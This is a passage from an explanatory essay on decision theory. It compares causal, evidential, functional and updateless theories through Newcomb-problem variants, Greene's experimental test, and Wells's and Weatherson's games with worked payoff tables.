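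The description of this predictor is incomplete, because the forecast affects what the player sees. Either forecast would come true for a player who would one-box on seeing the million and two-box on seeing an empty box, and either would be wrong for a player who would do the reverse. A complete description has to include what the predictor does about both kinds of player.

Gallow's Erica believes that a man who left the $1,000 behind in this game chose badly, although he ended up richer than she did. She says they faced different choices, since he saw a full box and she saw an empty one. This answer is consistent, but it means she can treat riches as a sign of rationality only among people with the same evidence. Her view also gives people a reason to avoid evidence. Wells calculates that, with a 90% reliable predictor, followers of EDT would pay up to $799,000 to avoid looking into the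 box before they chose.

Greene concludes that one-boxers' wealth does not vindicate evidential decision theory (EDT). He proposes judging decision theories by imaginary experiments that, like a pharmacist's drug tests, vary one thing and measure what follows. The result depends on what the experiment varies. The last column of the table shows the smoking case used in the tickle defence.

| What the experiment compares | Opaque box | Transparent boxes | Smoking lesion |
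|---|---|---|---|
| Acts, holding fixed whatever they do not cause | Two-box | Two-box | Smoke |
| Acts, holding fixed only what they give no evidence about | One-box | Two-box | Refrain, unless the tickle defence works |
| Decision theories, holding fixed whatever adopting them does not cause | One-box | One-box | Smoke |

The first row is CDT's test, the second is EDT's, and the third leads to Greene's "success-first" theories. Adopting a theory that recommends one-boxing can influence a later forecast, but adopting one that recommends against smoking doesn't affect whether someone has the lesion.

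To set up such an experiment, Greene assumes that the real chances match what the player believes. If she thinks the predictor is 90% accurate, the predictor in the imaginary trials is 90% accurate. He also assumes unlimited computing power and excludes rewards that essentially depend on which theory a player follows. Such rewards would invalidate the test, just as poisoning every patient who received a flu treatment would invalidate a trial of that treatment.

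To compare theories on a single problem, Greene therefore needs many runs with the same predictor and none with other predictors. He also needs to know when the predictor made its forecast, because his experiment begins when the player can adopt a theory. If the forecast was made before she was born, her theory cannot affect it, and the experiment would test whatever produced her rather than the rationality of her decisions.

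Timing also causes trouble for the success-first theories that Greene examines:

- David Gauthier's theory tells people to follow a plan that was best at some earlier time, but does not specify the time. One-boxing was the better plan before the forecast and two-boxing was the better plan after it.
- Edward McClennen's uses the time when the player made a resolution, which is no help to someone who first hears of the predictor when she sees the boxes.
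- Christopher Meacham's asks which strategy she would have chosen from her initial probabilities, before she had any evidence. On a causal reading, this depends on how likely she then thought it that the forecast was still to come. With a nearly perfect predictor, the theory recommends two-boxing if that probability is below about 0.001.

Greene doubts that anyone could assign that last probability. He thinks FDT might avoid the problem because it does not depend on time, but says it also needs experimental testing. FDT recommends taking one box even when the player can see the million. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* objects that FDT sometimes recommends an option certain to be worse than another, and taking only the million when the $1,000 is also visible fits that description. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the recommendation because the people who find the million are those who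 would leave the $1,000.

### Games that EDT's followers lose

Wells looked for a game in which everyone has an equal opportunity but EDT's followers still end up poorer. In his game, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. The player can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, and paying doesn't change what is inside.

A predictor also controls a light. It turns the light on if it expects her to take the box for free and the box contains the cheque, and off if it expects her to pay and the box contains the bill. Otherwise it sets the light at random. She may look at the light first, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

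With a perfect predictor, EDT recommends paying for the box whether the light is on or off. If the light is on, paying shows that the box contains the cheque, for a gain of $3,000, while taking it free is worth about $2,667. If the light is off, paying means an expected loss of about $3,667, while taking the box free means a certain loss of $4,000. Someone who knows she will follow EDT after looking at the light expects to lose $2,000. She therefore prefers to pay $2,000 not to look and then take the box free, for an average loss of $1,000. Someone who follows CDT looks at the light, takes the box free and gains $1,000 on average.

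Ahmed replies that the two players start in different positions, because each knows which theory she will follow later. Weatherson answers that the same is true in Newcomb's problem, where a follower of EDT expects the opaque box to be full and a follower of CDT expects it to be empty.

In Weatherson's game, the player sees how a fair coin landed and says "up" or "down". A demon that has predicted her strategy but hasn't seen the coin then guesses how it landed.

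| Coin and answer | Demon guesses right | Demon guesses wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, "up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "up" | 28 | 40 |
| Tails, "down" | 44 | 0 |

Everyone should say "up" after heads. After tails, EDT recommends "down", which earns 44 if the demon expected it, whereas "up" would leave the demon guessing at random and earn 34 on average. But a player who says "down" after tails also reveals when the coin landed heads, so she earns only 40 after heads and averages 42 overall. A causal theory that Gallow has defended recommends "up" after both heads and tails, which averages 127.

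If the prize were below 60 instead of 400, EDT's followers would be richer. Yet the two theories disagree only about what to do after tails, when nobody can win that prize. Weatherson thinks that for almost any two theories, there are cases that favour each. He therefore does not take his game to refute EDT, but he also thinks EDT's defenders cannot rely only on its followers ending up richer in Newcomb's problem.

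### Predictors who pay by theory

A constructed example shows how much the mix of problems can matter. Suppose a share g of predictors read players' minds, pay $1,000,000 to followers of CDT and pay nothing to anyone else. The others are perfect predictors who play Newcomb's game by the standard rule. Each player meets one predictor at random and can tell which kind it is. Followers of CDT then average

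g × $1,000,000 + (1 − g) × $1,000,

and followers of theories that recommend one-boxing average

(1 − g) × $1,000,000.

CDT's followers do better than one-boxers once g exceeds 999/1,999, or about 0.4998. At g = 0.6, CDT's followers average $600,400 and one-boxers average $400,000. Someone who could change her theory before any predictor examined her would then have good reason to adopt CDT, even by EDT's standards.

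Greene and Yudkowsky would both exclude the predictors who pay by theory. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* includes them but argues that they cancel out, since for every predictor who pays CDT's followers there could be one who pays FDT's. Let h be the share of predictors who pay only followers of one-boxing theories. CDT's followers then do better when

(g − h) × $1,000,000 > (1 − g − h) × $999,000.

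If g equals h, the comparison depends only on the standard predictors, so the one-boxers win. But if only one predictor in a thousand is standard, CDT's followers win once g exceeds h by about a tenth of a percentage point. The post's justification for equal weights is symmetry, which is an assumption about the population of predictors. As with Nomega and MetaOmega, a slight imbalance could reverse the result.

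If a player knows that she is facing one of the standard predictors, EDT still recommends one-boxing and CDT still recommends two-boxing, whatever g is. The predictors who pay by theory give nothing to someone who takes both boxes for another reason, so they do not reward two-boxing itself.

UDT also ignores them here, although it would take account of Upsilon. A follower of UDT is not a follower of CDT, whatever she does with a standard predictor, so a predictor who pays only CDT's followers would have given her nothing.
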